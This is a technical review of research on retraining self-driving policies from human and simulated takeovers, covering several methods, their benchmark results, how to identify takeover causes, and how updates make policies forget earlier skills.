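| Situation | Cases | Deployed policy | Direct imitation | Refined targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
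| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |
| Success rate | | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation, which trained on the recorded paths unchanged, was clearly better than no retraining, with a gain of 26 cases. It did worse in two situations, but only by five cut-in cases and one obstacle case, which could easily be chance, so the table is weak evidence that copying takeovers does harm. It is better evidence that copying takeovers teaches the policy less than training on the refined targets, which gained 63 cases.

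Using the scorer to choose only among the policy's original 32 paths gave 73.42 percent, less than direct imitation, so the human corrections mattered. Training the policy directly to raise the scorer's ratings of its paths gave 77.34 percent. Ren and colleagues suggest that the policy then drifts toward paths unlike those the scorer trained on, where those ratings may be unreliable.

They also changed parts of the method:

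| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.5% |
| Shifts of up to 1.5 seconds only | 75.9% |
| Shift of 0.5 seconds only | 75.3% |
| No random variations of the policy's paths | 73.2% |
| Five variations of each path instead of three | 78.6% |
| Scorer trained only to match recorded paths | 77.2% |
| Scorer trained to prefer the recorded path to the policy's plan | 76.3% |
| No six-second limit and no minimum margin | 79.4% |

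Among the shifts, adding the two longest made the biggest difference, which would fit if many drivers reacted about two seconds late. But each row has only one reported result, so some of the differences may be variation between training runs. Performance also dropped when the number of variations went from three to five. If the team chose three because it did best on this test, the headline figure is slightly too high.

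The other vehicles in the test repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. If the policy braked earlier than the original driver, the car behind would not slow down, and no other driver would use a gap the policy left. This can make a good decision fail or a bad one succeed, particularly at junctions, where drivers respond to each other.

The pass criteria also matter. Ren and colleagues list checks for invalid plans and for collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs. A car that missed its turn could apparently pass, although navigation was the largest single category of takeovers in the training data. A car that had simply become more timid might also do well. The researchers show one case in which the new policy brakes for a pedestrian, almost stops and then drives on, but measurements of progress or waiting time across all 587 cases would be more convincing.

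### Takeovers by a program

Most other research on this kind of training uses simulated takeovers, because carmakers rarely publish real ones. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the human driver is replaced by a program that has access to the exact position of everything in the CARLA simulator. The program monitors the policy and takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. *TakeAD* discards recordings in which the program itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

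In each round, the policy first learns to imitate the program, using the new takeovers together with all the earlier data. It then trains on the new takeovers alone with a preference loss:

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [log π(expert's action) − log π(policy's action)] − 0.1) + log σ(−0.1)

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to an action, and σ is the same function as in PPL's loss. The policy's action is the one that currently has the highest probability. If that action has a probability of 60 percent and the expert's has 15 percent, the loss is about 0.075. Once the expert's action becomes the most likely one, the loss is zero and training no longer adjusts that action's probability.

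Liu and colleagues tested the policy on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. One round of imitation raised the success rate from 25.35 to 29.82 percent. Preference training alone gave 33.18 percent, and both together gave 34.88 percent. This fits the PPL result, where the policy also needed to learn what not to do.

After four rounds, the driving score had risen from 61.82 to 71.39, and the success rate was 40.83 percent. A fifth round brought no clear gain. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the original policy, which detects traffic lights but not their colour, so more takeovers at red lights can't teach it to stop for them.

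### Putting the warning into words

Takeover records don't include a demonstration of the correct action for the moments just before the human intervened. One way to fill that gap is to shift a later correction back to those moments. *Learning from Mistakes* describes another method, TakeVLA, which supplies a sentence instead of a path. It retrains SimLingo, a policy that writes a short description of what it should do and why before it plans a path, so changing the description can change the driving.

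The takeovers again come from a program in CARLA. It steps in when the policy fails to slow down behind another vehicle, is about to crash or has got stuck in traffic. For the one second before each takeover, the software labels every frame with a warning that suits the cause, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. Training then uses

loss = language error + (1 − m) × driving error

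where m is 1 before the takeover and 0 at all other times. Before the takeover, the policy learns only what it should have written. During the takeover, it also learns the program's driving. A final stage of reinforcement learning lets it practise in scenes rebuilt from the takeovers.

After three rounds, success on Bench2Drive had risen from 64.84 to 73.73 percent and the driving score from 84.79 to 89.72. Average time-to-collision rose by 11.76 percent, from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds. Results from the first round show what each part added:

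| Training data and methods | Success | Time-to-collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Takeovers added | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
| Clearer language labels added | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Warnings before the takeover added | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning added | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

The takeovers account for most of the gain in success. The early warnings raised the success rate by less than one route in 220, but they added almost half a second to the average time-to-collision. The car kept a larger safety margin, mostly on routes it would have completed anyway. That margin is still valuable, because pass-or-fail scoring doesn't record near misses.

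This method would be harder to use with production cars. The program takes over for a known reason, so the software can write a suitable warning. When a driver brakes behind a van, the reason isn't recorded, and a wrong guess would train the policy to warn of a danger that wasn't there. Voice notes like those from the Porsche drivers could supply the reason, if ordinary drivers were willing to record them.

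### Human takeovers in a virtual car

*CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) collects human takeovers in simulation instead of on the road. Its policy, which also reasons in language, first drives alone through simulated traffic. When it crashes or gets stuck, the simulator replays the scene for a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset, who watches the policy and takes over if it gets into danger. Each takeover gives a pair of actions, the policy's and the driver's, and preference training makes the policy more likely to choose the driver's.

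In one scene, a car ahead changed lanes in the rain and revealed a broken-down vehicle. The original policy treated the lane change as opening up room ahead, kept its speed and braked too late. After training on the driver's takeover, the policy changed lanes early and avoided the collision.

On Dev10, a small selection of Bench2Drive routes, the driving score rose from 53.26 to 72.18 and the success rate from 20 to 50 percent. Those success rates would correspond to two and then five successes in ten drives. With so few routes, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The paper also unfairly compares these scores with other policies' scores on the full set of routes.

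Fang and colleagues say that cautious safety drivers help explain why the policy is slower relative to traffic than some of its rivals. That may be so, but training raised the policy's efficiency score, which measures speed relative to the surrounding traffic, from 91 to 145. The drivers also had an advantage over people on the road, because the simulator replayed only scenes in which the policy had already failed. Drivers who expect trouble will probably take over sooner and with better reason than ordinary commuters.

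| Method | Source of takeovers | What the policy learns from | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers of production cars | Recorded paths, some replaced by higher-scoring ones | 70.87% → 81.60% |
| TakeAD | Program in CARLA | Imitation, then preferences | 25.35% → 40.83% |
| TakeVLA | Program in CARLA | Imitation, early warnings, reinforcement learning | 64.84% → 73.73% |
| CoReVLA | People in a virtual-reality simulator | Preferences | 20% → 50% |

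The gains are a poor guide to which method is best, because the policies started at very different levels and only TakeAD and TakeVLA used the same test. Ren and colleagues' result is the most relevant to a carmaker because it is the only one based on imperfect takeovers by real drivers. The simulated studies show what different training signals can do when takeovers are prompt and their causes are known.

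### Telling a useful record from a misleading one

A takeover record is useful when the data that the policy receives shows why the driver took over. But in 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases that Wang and Zhou reviewed, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the car's own tracking data. In the tracking data, the driver seems to have braked for no reason. Training a policy that relies on this data could teach it to brake at random, when the fault lies in the detection system.

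To serve as an example, the driver's correction must also have worked. Wang and Zhou count a conflict as over when, for at least a second, the car has stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or time-to-collision has returned to its earlier level. They estimate that about three-quarters of the takeovers that began while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead reached this point within five seconds. The rest deserve a closer look before being used as examples, though a slow recovery may only mean the situation was worse.

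It helps to know when the car's mistake began. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula for human braking to what drivers did after taking over, and applied it to the seconds before the takeover. If a person would have begun to slow down but the car didn't, the gap between the formula's braking and the car's grows. Takeovers were more likely when this gap was larger, but adding it to the distance and speed data improved predictions of takeovers only slightly. The gap could help reviewers find when a braking error began, but it can't replace them.

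The most difficult problem is a record that doesn't include the driver's reason for taking over. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) discards a robotaxi takeover as casual if no other road user behaved unusually beforehand, but this rule would also discard a takeover made because the car missed a turn on an empty road. Human reviewers aren't fully reliable either. Members of Wang and Zhou's team relabelled 325 recordings by what the car was doing, such as turning or following, and agreed with the original label only 79 percent of the time. That task is easier than deciding whether the driver was right to take over.

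A team can measure the problem in its own data by having two people independently review a few hundred takeovers. The reviewers mark whether the policy's plan was unsafe, broke a rule, missed the route or merely differed from what the driver preferred, and when the trouble began. If 30 percent of the takeovers reflect only preference, direct imitation will train the policy on individual drivers' habits in those records.

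An unnecessary takeover can still be of some use, because the 30 seconds after it contain ordinary human driving, and the policy plan that the driver overrode may have been the right training target.

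## Making one takeover improve driving in many situations

Suppose a policy approaches a junction too fast, the supervisor brakes, and the team retrains the policy on the recording. The next day, the car slows down in the right place. The policy may have learned to slow for pedestrians stepping off the kerb or to slow beside the bakery on that corner, and another drive through the same junction can't show which.

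A takeover has produced a *lasting gain* if the retrained policy meets three conditions:

- It handles other situations of the same kind, including ones it never trained on.
- It still handles them after later updates.
- People have to take over less often in those situations.

A policy that has memorised one junction does not meet the first condition. Memorising a junction helps somewhat on a bus route, where the vehicle passes it many times a day, but the traffic is different each time.

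### Turning one recording into many scenes

One takeover shows the policy a single approach at a single speed. Software can rebuild the scene in a simulator and vary it, but the simulation needs rules for how the other road users behave. If they all repeat their recorded movements, the policy can succeed by fitting its driving to those exact movements. If reactive models control them from the start, a cyclist who swerved in the recording may never swerve in the simulation, which would remove the danger.

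*Autonomous Driving Policy Continual Learning With One-Shot Disengagement Case* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. The other road users first follow the recording, then switch to models that react to the car. If the cyclist swerves after three seconds, the swerve may not happen when the switch comes at two seconds, and a switch at eight seconds leaves nearly the whole scene fixed, so the policy can memorise it. Switching soon after the swerve keeps the danger and varies what follows. Cao and colleagues tested this on takeovers from a car on open roads, and report that the policy learned to handle the original cases and similar ones.

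*World Engine* offers finer control because it stores each vehicle and pedestrian separately from the background. Engineers can move one, remove it or give it a new destination. Some vehicles can repeat their recorded movements while others follow a simple rule or a learned model, so the same starting point may lead to cooperative, hesitant or aggressive driving.

### Working out what caused the takeover

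Varying a scene helps only if the variations keep whatever made the person take over. DRARL, a successor to Cao and colleagues' method, tries to find this automatically:

1. A network learns from the policy's past driving to predict where each road user could be one second later.
2. For each moment in the recording, the software draws 1,000 predictions and compares them with where the road user actually went.
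3. If the actual position had a probability below 0.01 percent, the movement counts as outside the policy's experience. The first such movement marks the start of the cause, and the takeover marks its end.
4. If no road user moved unexpectedly, the software discards the takeover.
5. Otherwise, the policy practises by reinforcement learning in a rebuilt scene that includes the road user responsible.

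Each practice drive uses one of two versions, chosen at random. In one, the road user starts reacting to the car at the start of the cause, so the unusual movement probably doesn't happen. In the other, the road user starts reacting only at the end of the cause, so the movement always happens. Mixing the two should discourage the policy from stopping for every pedestrian.

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 robotaxi takeovers from Beijing and Guangzhou. In CARLA, they rebuilt 100 cases where a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road and 100 where an overtaking vehicle cuts back in. They trained on fewer than 5 percent of these cases and tested on all of them. A drive passed if the car neither collided nor got stuck.

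| Training | Crossing: collided | Crossing: stuck | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: stuck | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Cause placed at random | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

This is good evidence for the first condition, because at least 95 of the 100 cases of each kind were new to the policy. The second row also shows that the timing of the cause matters, since that method differed from DRARL only in placing the cause at random. Starting practice at the moment of takeover barely improved the policy, for the same reason that late corrections make poor training targets, but starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

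DRARL made the car more cautious than plain replay, which never left it stuck. The researchers included harmless test cases, such as a vehicle drifting slightly within its own lane, to detect excessive caution. But they combined the harmless and dangerous cases into one result for each kind of scene, so it is unclear which accounted for most of the 18 and 13 percent of drives in which the car got stuck. All the tests were in simulation, on the map used for the policy's original training, and none followed the policy through later updates.

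Zhou and colleagues tested the rule for discarding takeovers on 2,400 frames of ordinary driving, treating each frame as a takeover without a cause. The software correctly found no cause in 92.5 percent of them. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away raised this to 99.7 percent. The test measures only false alarms, so it doesn't show how often the rule discards a real failure, such as a missed turn on an empty road.

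### Safe and unsafe versions of a bus route

*DTCCL* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a different method to city buses. The buses drive fixed routes, and takeovers cluster at a few difficult places, such as left turns across traffic and narrow merges. The team replayed the recorded takeovers in simulation and kept 756 in which the existing policy consistently failed. This filter is more direct than DRARL's because it checks whether the policy fails and doesn't assume a cause.

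For each of these cases, the software makes safe and unsafe variants of the moments before the takeover. To make a safe variant, it either slightly changes the bus's position, heading or speed while keeping it on the road and clear of other vehicles, or removes road users who don't affect the bus. To make an unsafe variant, it puts a slow or braking vehicle in front of the bus, pushes the bus toward a collision, or removes vehicles that the bus was responding to.

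The policy's network turns every scene into a list of numbers before it plans a path. Training makes the list for the recorded scene, z, more like the list for its safe variant, z⁺, and less like the list for its unsafe variant, z⁻:

loss = −log [e^(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / (e^(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + e^(sim(z, z⁻)/τ))]

The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists, so it is 1 when they point the same way, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. With τ = 0.1, similarities of 0.8 to the safe variant and 0.6 to the unsafe one give a loss of 0.13, and swapping them raises the loss to 2.13. The policy also imitates the person's correction in the recorded scene and its safe variants, but not any driving from the unsafe variants, since nobody drove them.

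DTCCL's labels can be wrong. Removing the vehicle ahead often makes a road safer, but the method labels the resulting scene an unsafe variant. A policy that learned this contrast too literally might treat an empty lane as a hazard.

### What the 48.6 percent gain measures

The abstract of *DTCCL* states that the method improves overall planning performance by 48.6 percent compared with direct retraining, which means imitating the human corrections without any variants. The results section gives the same figure as the gain over the original policy, before any retraining. The published scores support neither:

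| | Original policy | Direct retraining | Safe variants added | DTCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 44.56 | 51.53 | 51.23 | 69.66 |
| Collisions | 94.61 | 94.49 | 94.05 | 96.48 |
| Time-to-collision | 42.87 | 60.04 | 60.72 | 85.67 |
| Progress | 41.08 | 44.50 | 37.74 | 75.42 |
| Comfort | 61.28 | 60.88 | 61.00 | 58.70 |

Higher is better in every row. The score of 69.66 is 35 percent higher than the 51.53 from direct retraining and 56 percent higher than the original policy's score. A gain of 48.6 percent would require a starting score of about 46.9, which doesn't appear in the table. A team quoting the result should say the score rose by 18 points over direct retraining.

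The score is a weighted combination of safety, comfort and progress from the team's own simulator, not a count of takeovers. Most of the improvement came from keeping larger gaps to other vehicles and getting further along the route. The collision score rose by only 2 points, but it was already near its maximum. If that score is roughly the percentage of drives without a collision, collisions fell from 5.5 to 3.5 percent of drives.

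Adding only safe variants didn't help and lowered the score for staying on the road from 99 to 92, so DTCCL's advantage seems to come from contrasting safe variants with unsafe ones. The comparison reports one result per method, without repeated runs.

It is less clear whether the gain would last. The test set has more than 2,500 scenes, each from a past takeover, but Yang and colleagues don't say whether it includes the 756 training cases. Even if it doesn't, the buses drive a fixed route, so a test scene can come from the same junction as a training case. The results also cover only one update, and the paper gives no takeover rate for buses running the new policy.

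### Learning from mistakes before anyone takes over

A team that can rebuild scenes can search for a policy's mistakes without waiting for a person to notice them. Rollout-Retrieval Lifelong Policy Learning (R2LPL) comes from *Learning from Mistakes* by Gong, Wang and colleagues, not the TakeVLA paper whose title begins the same way. R2LPL runs the policy in simulated nuPlan scenes and checks for collisions, departures from the road, times-to-collision under one second, and moments when the policy waits or moves very differently from the human in the recording.

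After a crash, the software goes back over the previous four seconds. At each step, it searches a library of 4,096 short paths for one that would still have worked. If no path avoids the failure, it discards that step, because by then no lesson about steering or braking would have helped. Otherwise it scores each workable path:

score = w₁ × rules + w₂ × route + w₃ × human

The first term combines safety, progress and comfort, the second measures how well the path follows the route, and the third measures how closely it matches what the human did. The weights depend on how far the car has strayed from the human's recorded position:

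| Car's state | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 metre, with similar speed and heading | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Within 5 metres, with a roughly similar heading | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Further away | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Suppose the car at the cones is 3 metres from where the human was, so the human's path is no longer a good example for it. Braking scores 0.9 for rules, 0.8 for route and 0.2 for matching the human. Swerving back to the human's path scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9. With the middle row of weights, braking gets 0.84 and swerving gets 0.58, so the policy learns to brake. With the top row, braking would get 0.33 and swerving 0.85, so the policy would learn to swerve.

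In each round, the policy trains on new corrections together with stored older ones. On 272 difficult nuPlan scenes, the score rose from 60.67 to 83.51 after five rounds. The first round improved the collision score from 76 to 91 but cut progress from 95 to 75, and later rounds restored most of the progress. A version that didn't retrain on older corrections reached 79.51 after four rounds and fell to 76.17 after the fifth, so training on new corrections can apparently make the policy forget older ones, even when all the corrections are sound.

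R2LPL collected its corrections from the same scenes it used for the final score, so its gain is weak evidence that the policy can handle new places. Training on the human recordings of those scenes raised the score by only 0.12 points, so copying the human driving can't explain the gain. The policy could still have memorised its own corrections. A second test partly checks for this by making the other vehicles react to the car instead of repeating their recorded movements. The score still rose, from 65.25 to 78.38, although the policy hadn't been trained on reactive traffic. But the places were the same, and a test on scenes not used in training would be more convincing.

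### Can a policy drive better than its teacher?

A policy that only copies a person tends to drive about as well as that person. To drive better, it needs another standard to learn from, such as a reward or a set of driving rules.

R2LPL's best result on the difficult scenes was 86.54, slightly above the 85.96 for replaying the human's recorded driving. But that was the best of ten rounds, chosen by test score, and the policy stayed below the human replay on the two other sets of scenes. Its lead was larger when the other vehicles reacted, at 78.38 to 68.80 after five rounds, but that comparison is unfair to the human, whose recorded path can't adjust to changes in traffic.

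*Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces C-HAC, a method from the team behind H-DSAC that trains two policies. The first learns from takeovers in essentially the same way as H-DSAC. The second starts as a copy of the first, then trains without a person to maximise a programmed reward, which encourages the overtaking that cautious supervisors avoid.

Letting the second policy drive whenever its action looks better would be risky, because early estimates of reward are unreliable. C-HAC therefore computes how confident it is in the improvement:

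P = 1 − Φ((Q_g − Q_r) / √(σ_r² + σ_g²))

Q_g and Q_r are the expected rewards for the actions of the human-guided and the reward-seeking policy. σ_g and σ_r are the uncertainties in those estimates, and Φ converts the result into the probability P. The reward-seeking policy drives only if P is above 0.85. If its action has an expected reward of 52 and the human-guided one 50, with an uncertainty of 1 in each, P is 0.92 and the reward-seeking policy drives. With an uncertainty of 3 in each, P is 0.68 and the human-guided policy keeps control.

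In MetaDrive, a person supervised the first 50,000 steps and drove about 15,000 of them. The policies then trained for another 950,000 steps alone.

| Driver | Return | Collisions per drive | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 378 | 0.39 | 97% |
| Human-guided policy | 353 | 0.31 | 83% |
| C-HAC | 393 | 0.16 | 91% |
| DSAC, no human | 349 | 0.47 | 77% |

C-HAC beat the person on return and collisions but reached its destination less often, failing in 9 percent of drives compared with the person's 3 percent. C-HAC was trained to maximise the reward that return measures, while the person wasn't trying to maximise it. The person's collision figure is also doubtful, because the same table lists 23 collisions in what the paper describes as 100 drives, or 0.23 per drive. The person's drives were collected as training data and may not have covered the test scenes. C-HAC appears to have improved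 on the policy its teacher produced and, by some measures, on the teacher.

About 140 of C-HAC's 176 training collisions happened in the second stage, after the person had left, which rules out that stage on a public road. When Li and colleagues trained the policy on reward alone after the human stage, its performance fell by 70 percent. Switching between policies without requiring confidence limited the fall to 50 percent, and the full method limited it to 20 percent. In their campus road test, a person supervised all the training and the two stages weren't compared, so the test doesn't show that the second stage helps on a real road.

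### From one roadworks site to a held-out test

Imagine that cones close the right-hand lane at a roadworks site. An excavator stands behind them and a van is driving in the left lane. The policy starts to move over too late, and the supervisor brakes and merges behind the van. DRARL would probably discard this takeover, because neither the cones nor the van did anything unexpected. A team can still make use of it:

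1. **Confirm the failure.** Rebuild the scene and let the policy drive it 20 times from slightly different positions. Suppose it fails 18 times.
2. **Find the cause.** Change one thing at a time. Without the excavator, the policy fails 17 times, and without the van 18 times. With the cones moved to the verge, it never fails. The closed lane is the cause, and the excavator is irrelevant.
3. **Build the family.** Vary the closed side (2 options), the length of the row of cones (4), the gap in the next lane (5) and the car's speed (3). This gives 120 scenes. Discard those in which no safe path exists, and remove or replace the excavator in most of the rest.
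4. **Add harmless versions.** Include scenes with cones beside an open lane, where the car should drive on normally.
5. **Hold out whole sites.** Take 60 test scenes from 12 other roadworks sites, and keep every recording of those sites out of training. Splitting variations of the original site at random would put near-copies of the training scenes in the test.
6. **Compare three policies.** Test the original policy, one retrained on the single recording and one retrained on the family.

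The results might look like this:

| Test | Original | Single recording | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded site, 20 drives | 2 passed | 19 passed | 19 passed |
| Lane closed at other sites, 60 drives | 15 passed | 18 passed | 45 passed |
| Cones beside an open lane, 60 drives | 57 passed | 41 passed | 55 passed |

The two retrained policies look equally good at the recorded site. The other sites show that the policy trained on the single recording has mostly memorised that site, and in open-lane scenes it now brakes for harmless cones.

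These tests cover only the first condition for a lasting gain. For the second, the team should keep the held-out scenes and rerun them after every later update. For the third, it should count takeovers per roadworks site passed, because takeovers per kilometre would depend on how many sites the route had. If the policy needed help at 24 of 200 sites before the update and 8 of 200 afterwards, the drop would probably not be due to chance.

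### When the imagined scenes share the wrong feature

The main objection to all these methods is that software may preserve the wrong part of the original scene. If every variation of the roadworks contains a yellow excavator, the policy can learn to change lanes for yellow vehicles. It will then pass every simulated test that also contains one, and the team will measure an improvement that doesn't carry over to real roads.

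*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, raises this problem for software that generates dangerous scenes. Such software aims for a proxy for danger, such as a small gap between vehicles, and can produce scenes that are physically or behaviourally implausible, or may keep producing the same few kinds of danger. The survey finds no standard way to measure whether generated scenes are causally plausible or whether training on them makes driving safer. Ren and colleagues warn that differences between simulation and the road can limit how well such gains carry over.

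Starting from real recordings, as *World Engine* does, makes the layout and traffic more believable. But it doesn't identify the cause, since a faithful copy of the roadworks contains both the excavator and the cones. DRARL gives better evidence about the cause, because its inferred cause did better than a randomly placed one, which suggests that the inferred one carried real information. But DRARL tested both in the same simulator, with the same kinds of reactive models that the policy had trained with.

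Removing suspected causes one at a time, as in the roadworks example, tests the objection directly. It can still miss a cause that nobody thinks to remove, or two causes that matter only together. Testing at other sites helps, because an accidental feature of one site is unlikely to appear at all twelve.

The policy could still rely on features introduced by the simulator itself, such as cones that always look slightly blurred, because these would appear at every rebuilt site. The team can check for this by giving the policy real camera images from the held-out sites and seeing whether it plans to change lanes as early as it did in simulation. Finally, the team tests the policy on supervised drives past roadworks it has never seen.

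## How driving policies forget and how to detect it

A policy that learns to change lanes early at roadworks may become worse at merging. Both manoeuvres depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers the error in takeover scenes can raise it in other scenes.

### How one update damages another skill

Suppose a policy chooses how hard to brake, on a scale from 0 to 1, beside a row of parked cars. In ordinary driving the right value is 0.1. In the takeover recordings, a pedestrian steps out between the cars and the right value is 0.9. If a single weight w sets the braking in both situations, the squared errors are (w − 0.1)² for ordinary driving and (w − 0.9)² for the pedestrian.

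The policy starts at w = 0.1 and trains only on the takeovers. With a step size of 0.25, each step closes half of the remaining gap to 0.9:

| Training steps | w | Error with pedestrian | Error in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The error on the takeover scenes has dropped by 98 percent, and the car now brakes hard beside every row of parked cars.

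One weight can't satisfy both situations. A real network has millions of weights and can usually represent both skills, but it can still forget. For example, we can add a second weight v that acts only when the policy detects a pedestrian, so that braking is w without one and w + v with one. Setting w = 0.1 and v = 0.8 gives the right braking in both situations. Training on the pedestrian scenes alone won't find these values, because both weights affect the error equally in those scenes, so every step changes them by the same amount. Starting from w = 0.1 and v = 0, training stops at w = 0.5 and v = 0.4. The car then brakes correctly for pedestrians but far too hard without them, because the takeover data had no scenes without pedestrians to keep w at 0.1.

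*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves that exact Bayesian updating, which combines new evidence with everything already learned, doesn't forget. Forgetting therefore depends on how a policy is trained as well as on how much it can store.

*MindDrive* describes similar interference in a policy built on a language model. The policy first chooses a manoeuvre in words, such as "slow down", and then plans a path to match. When both steps shared one set of trainable weights, reinforcement learning on the choice of manoeuvre also made the paths worse. Using separate weights for each step avoided this, although the evidence is a set of example drives without scores.

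### Why takeover data are especially risky

Takeovers are rare, so a team usually trains on a small set many times, and the network can fit the details of those scenes. Takeovers also cluster around a few places and manoeuvres, so many training steps push the weights in similar directions. In most takeover recordings somebody brakes or steers away from something, whereas in ordinary driving the right action is usually to carry on.

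Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used reinforcement learning to retrain a policy on the scenes it handled worst. Its total NAVSIM score rose from 87.0 to 87.9 and its collision score from 98.1 to 99.0, but its progress score fell from 81.8 to 80.9. When the policy also had to keep imitating human driving, progress rose to 84.3 and the total to 89.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy retrained without imitation had overfitted to the difficult scenes and overwritten general driving skill. In another comparison, continual reinforcement learning lowered the total score by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

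The content of the new data can matter as much as the amount. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded driving scenes, one group at a time. One group, labelled "stationary in traffic", caused most of the damage to a version of Diffusion Planner that trained only small added layers. Training on it raised the average path error on the other six groups by 8 to 10 metres, whether it came first, fourth or last. When every group was cut to 10,000 samples, it still added 3.9 metres, far more than any other group.

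These were recordings of human driving, not takeovers, and only 4 percent of the training scenes in that group matched its label. The researchers also left out a weight-averaging step from the planner's usual training, which may have made it more fragile. Even so, the result suggests that updating on one narrow collection of scenes can be risky.

A skill learned from a few corrections may be easy to lose at the next update. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) added types of road user to a motion-prediction model in stages. The model was more prone to forget the types added later, which the paper attributes partly to having fewer examples of them.

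### Measuring what a policy has lost

Let Q(i, j) be the success rate of version i on skill j. Version 0 is the policy in service, and update j trains skill j. After K updates, a team can calculate three things for each skill:

- Change from the deployed version: Q(K, j) − Q(0, j)
- Backward transfer: Q(K, j) − Q(j, j), usually averaged over every trained skill except the last
- Forgetting: the highest Q(i, j) from version j onward, minus Q(K, j)

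Suppose a team first trains on takeovers at roadworks, then on takeovers in left turns. It tests each version on the same 100 scenes per skill:

| Skill | Deployed version | After roadworks update | After left-turn update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 40% | 85% | 70% |
| Left turns | 50% | 48% | 90% |
| Merging | 90% | 86% | 74% |
| Average | 60% | 73% | 78% |

The average rises by 18 points, so both updates would look successful in a report that gave only the average. Backward transfer for roadworks is 70 − 85 = −15 points, and forgetting is 15 points. Merging fell by 16 points, but neither measure covers it because no update trained it. Only the comparison with the deployed version shows this drop. Li and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a *sentinel*, a group of scenes on which the team tests the policy after every update but never trains it.

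A good forgetting score can also result from a failure to learn. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (2023) points out that a model that never succeeds at anything has a forgetting score of zero.

Success rates hide some of the losses within a skill. Suppose the old version passed 90 of 100 merging scenes, and the new version fails 20 of those 90 but passes 4 that the old one failed. The success rate falls by 16 points, to 74 percent, although 20 scenes got worse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these 20 scenes negative flips and divides them by all the cases, which gives 20 percent. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language models, divides by the cases the old model got right, which gives 20/90, or 22 percent. A team should state which denominator it uses, since the two rates can differ widely for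 a skill at which the old version often failed.

In *ContinualDrive*, whether the planner seemed to have forgotten depended on the measure. Over 12 series of updates to PlanTF, the average backward transfer was −0.007 on a closed-loop score from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the final versions scored 0.135 below the deployed one. Backward transfer counts only changes that happen after training on each group, and most of the loss was already present by then. Comparing planned paths with recorded human paths was also misleading, because it rated 6 of the 12 final versions better than the deployed planner, while all 12 scored lower in closed-loop tests.

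Li and colleagues also trained on all seven groups at once. When all its weights were trained this way, PlanTF had a final score of 0.480, compared with 0.258 for training in sequence and 0.528 for the deployed version. Training in sequence therefore accounts for much of the loss, but something else in the training also made the planner worse.

### Too many rounds in MindDrive

The cause of the fall in *MindDrive*'s success rate is also unclear. Its policy learned first by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on 44 simulated routes. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or leaving the route. The policy was tested on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, which appear to include the 44 used for reinforcement learning.

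| Rounds of reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 75.85 | 75.71 | 78.04 | 77.38 | 74.12 | 73.69 |
| Success | 49.30% | 48.61% | 55.09% | 53.24% | 46.30% | 45.12% |
| Merging | 30.26% | 28.95% | 32.89% | 34.21% | 27.63% | 28.37% |
| Overtaking | 66.67% | 64.44% | 75.56% | 64.44% | 53.33% | 48.89% |
| Emergency braking | 60.00% | 60.00% | 68.33% | 66.67% | 61.67% | 61.07% |
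| Giving way | 33.33% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 50.00% | 40.00% |
| Traffic signs | 56.91% | 54.26% | 57.89% | 61.05% | 54.21% | 55.38% |

Two rounds worked best. By the fifth, the driving score had fallen from 78.04 to 73.69, and both it and the success rate were lower than before any reinforcement learning. Overtaking declined the most, and its percentages are consistent with 34 successes on 45 test routes after two rounds and 22 after five.

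*MindDrive* concludes that too many updates on recent drives made the policy overfit to them and forget the broader understanding of scenes it had gained from imitation. This happened even though training penalised large changes in how the policy chose manoeuvres.

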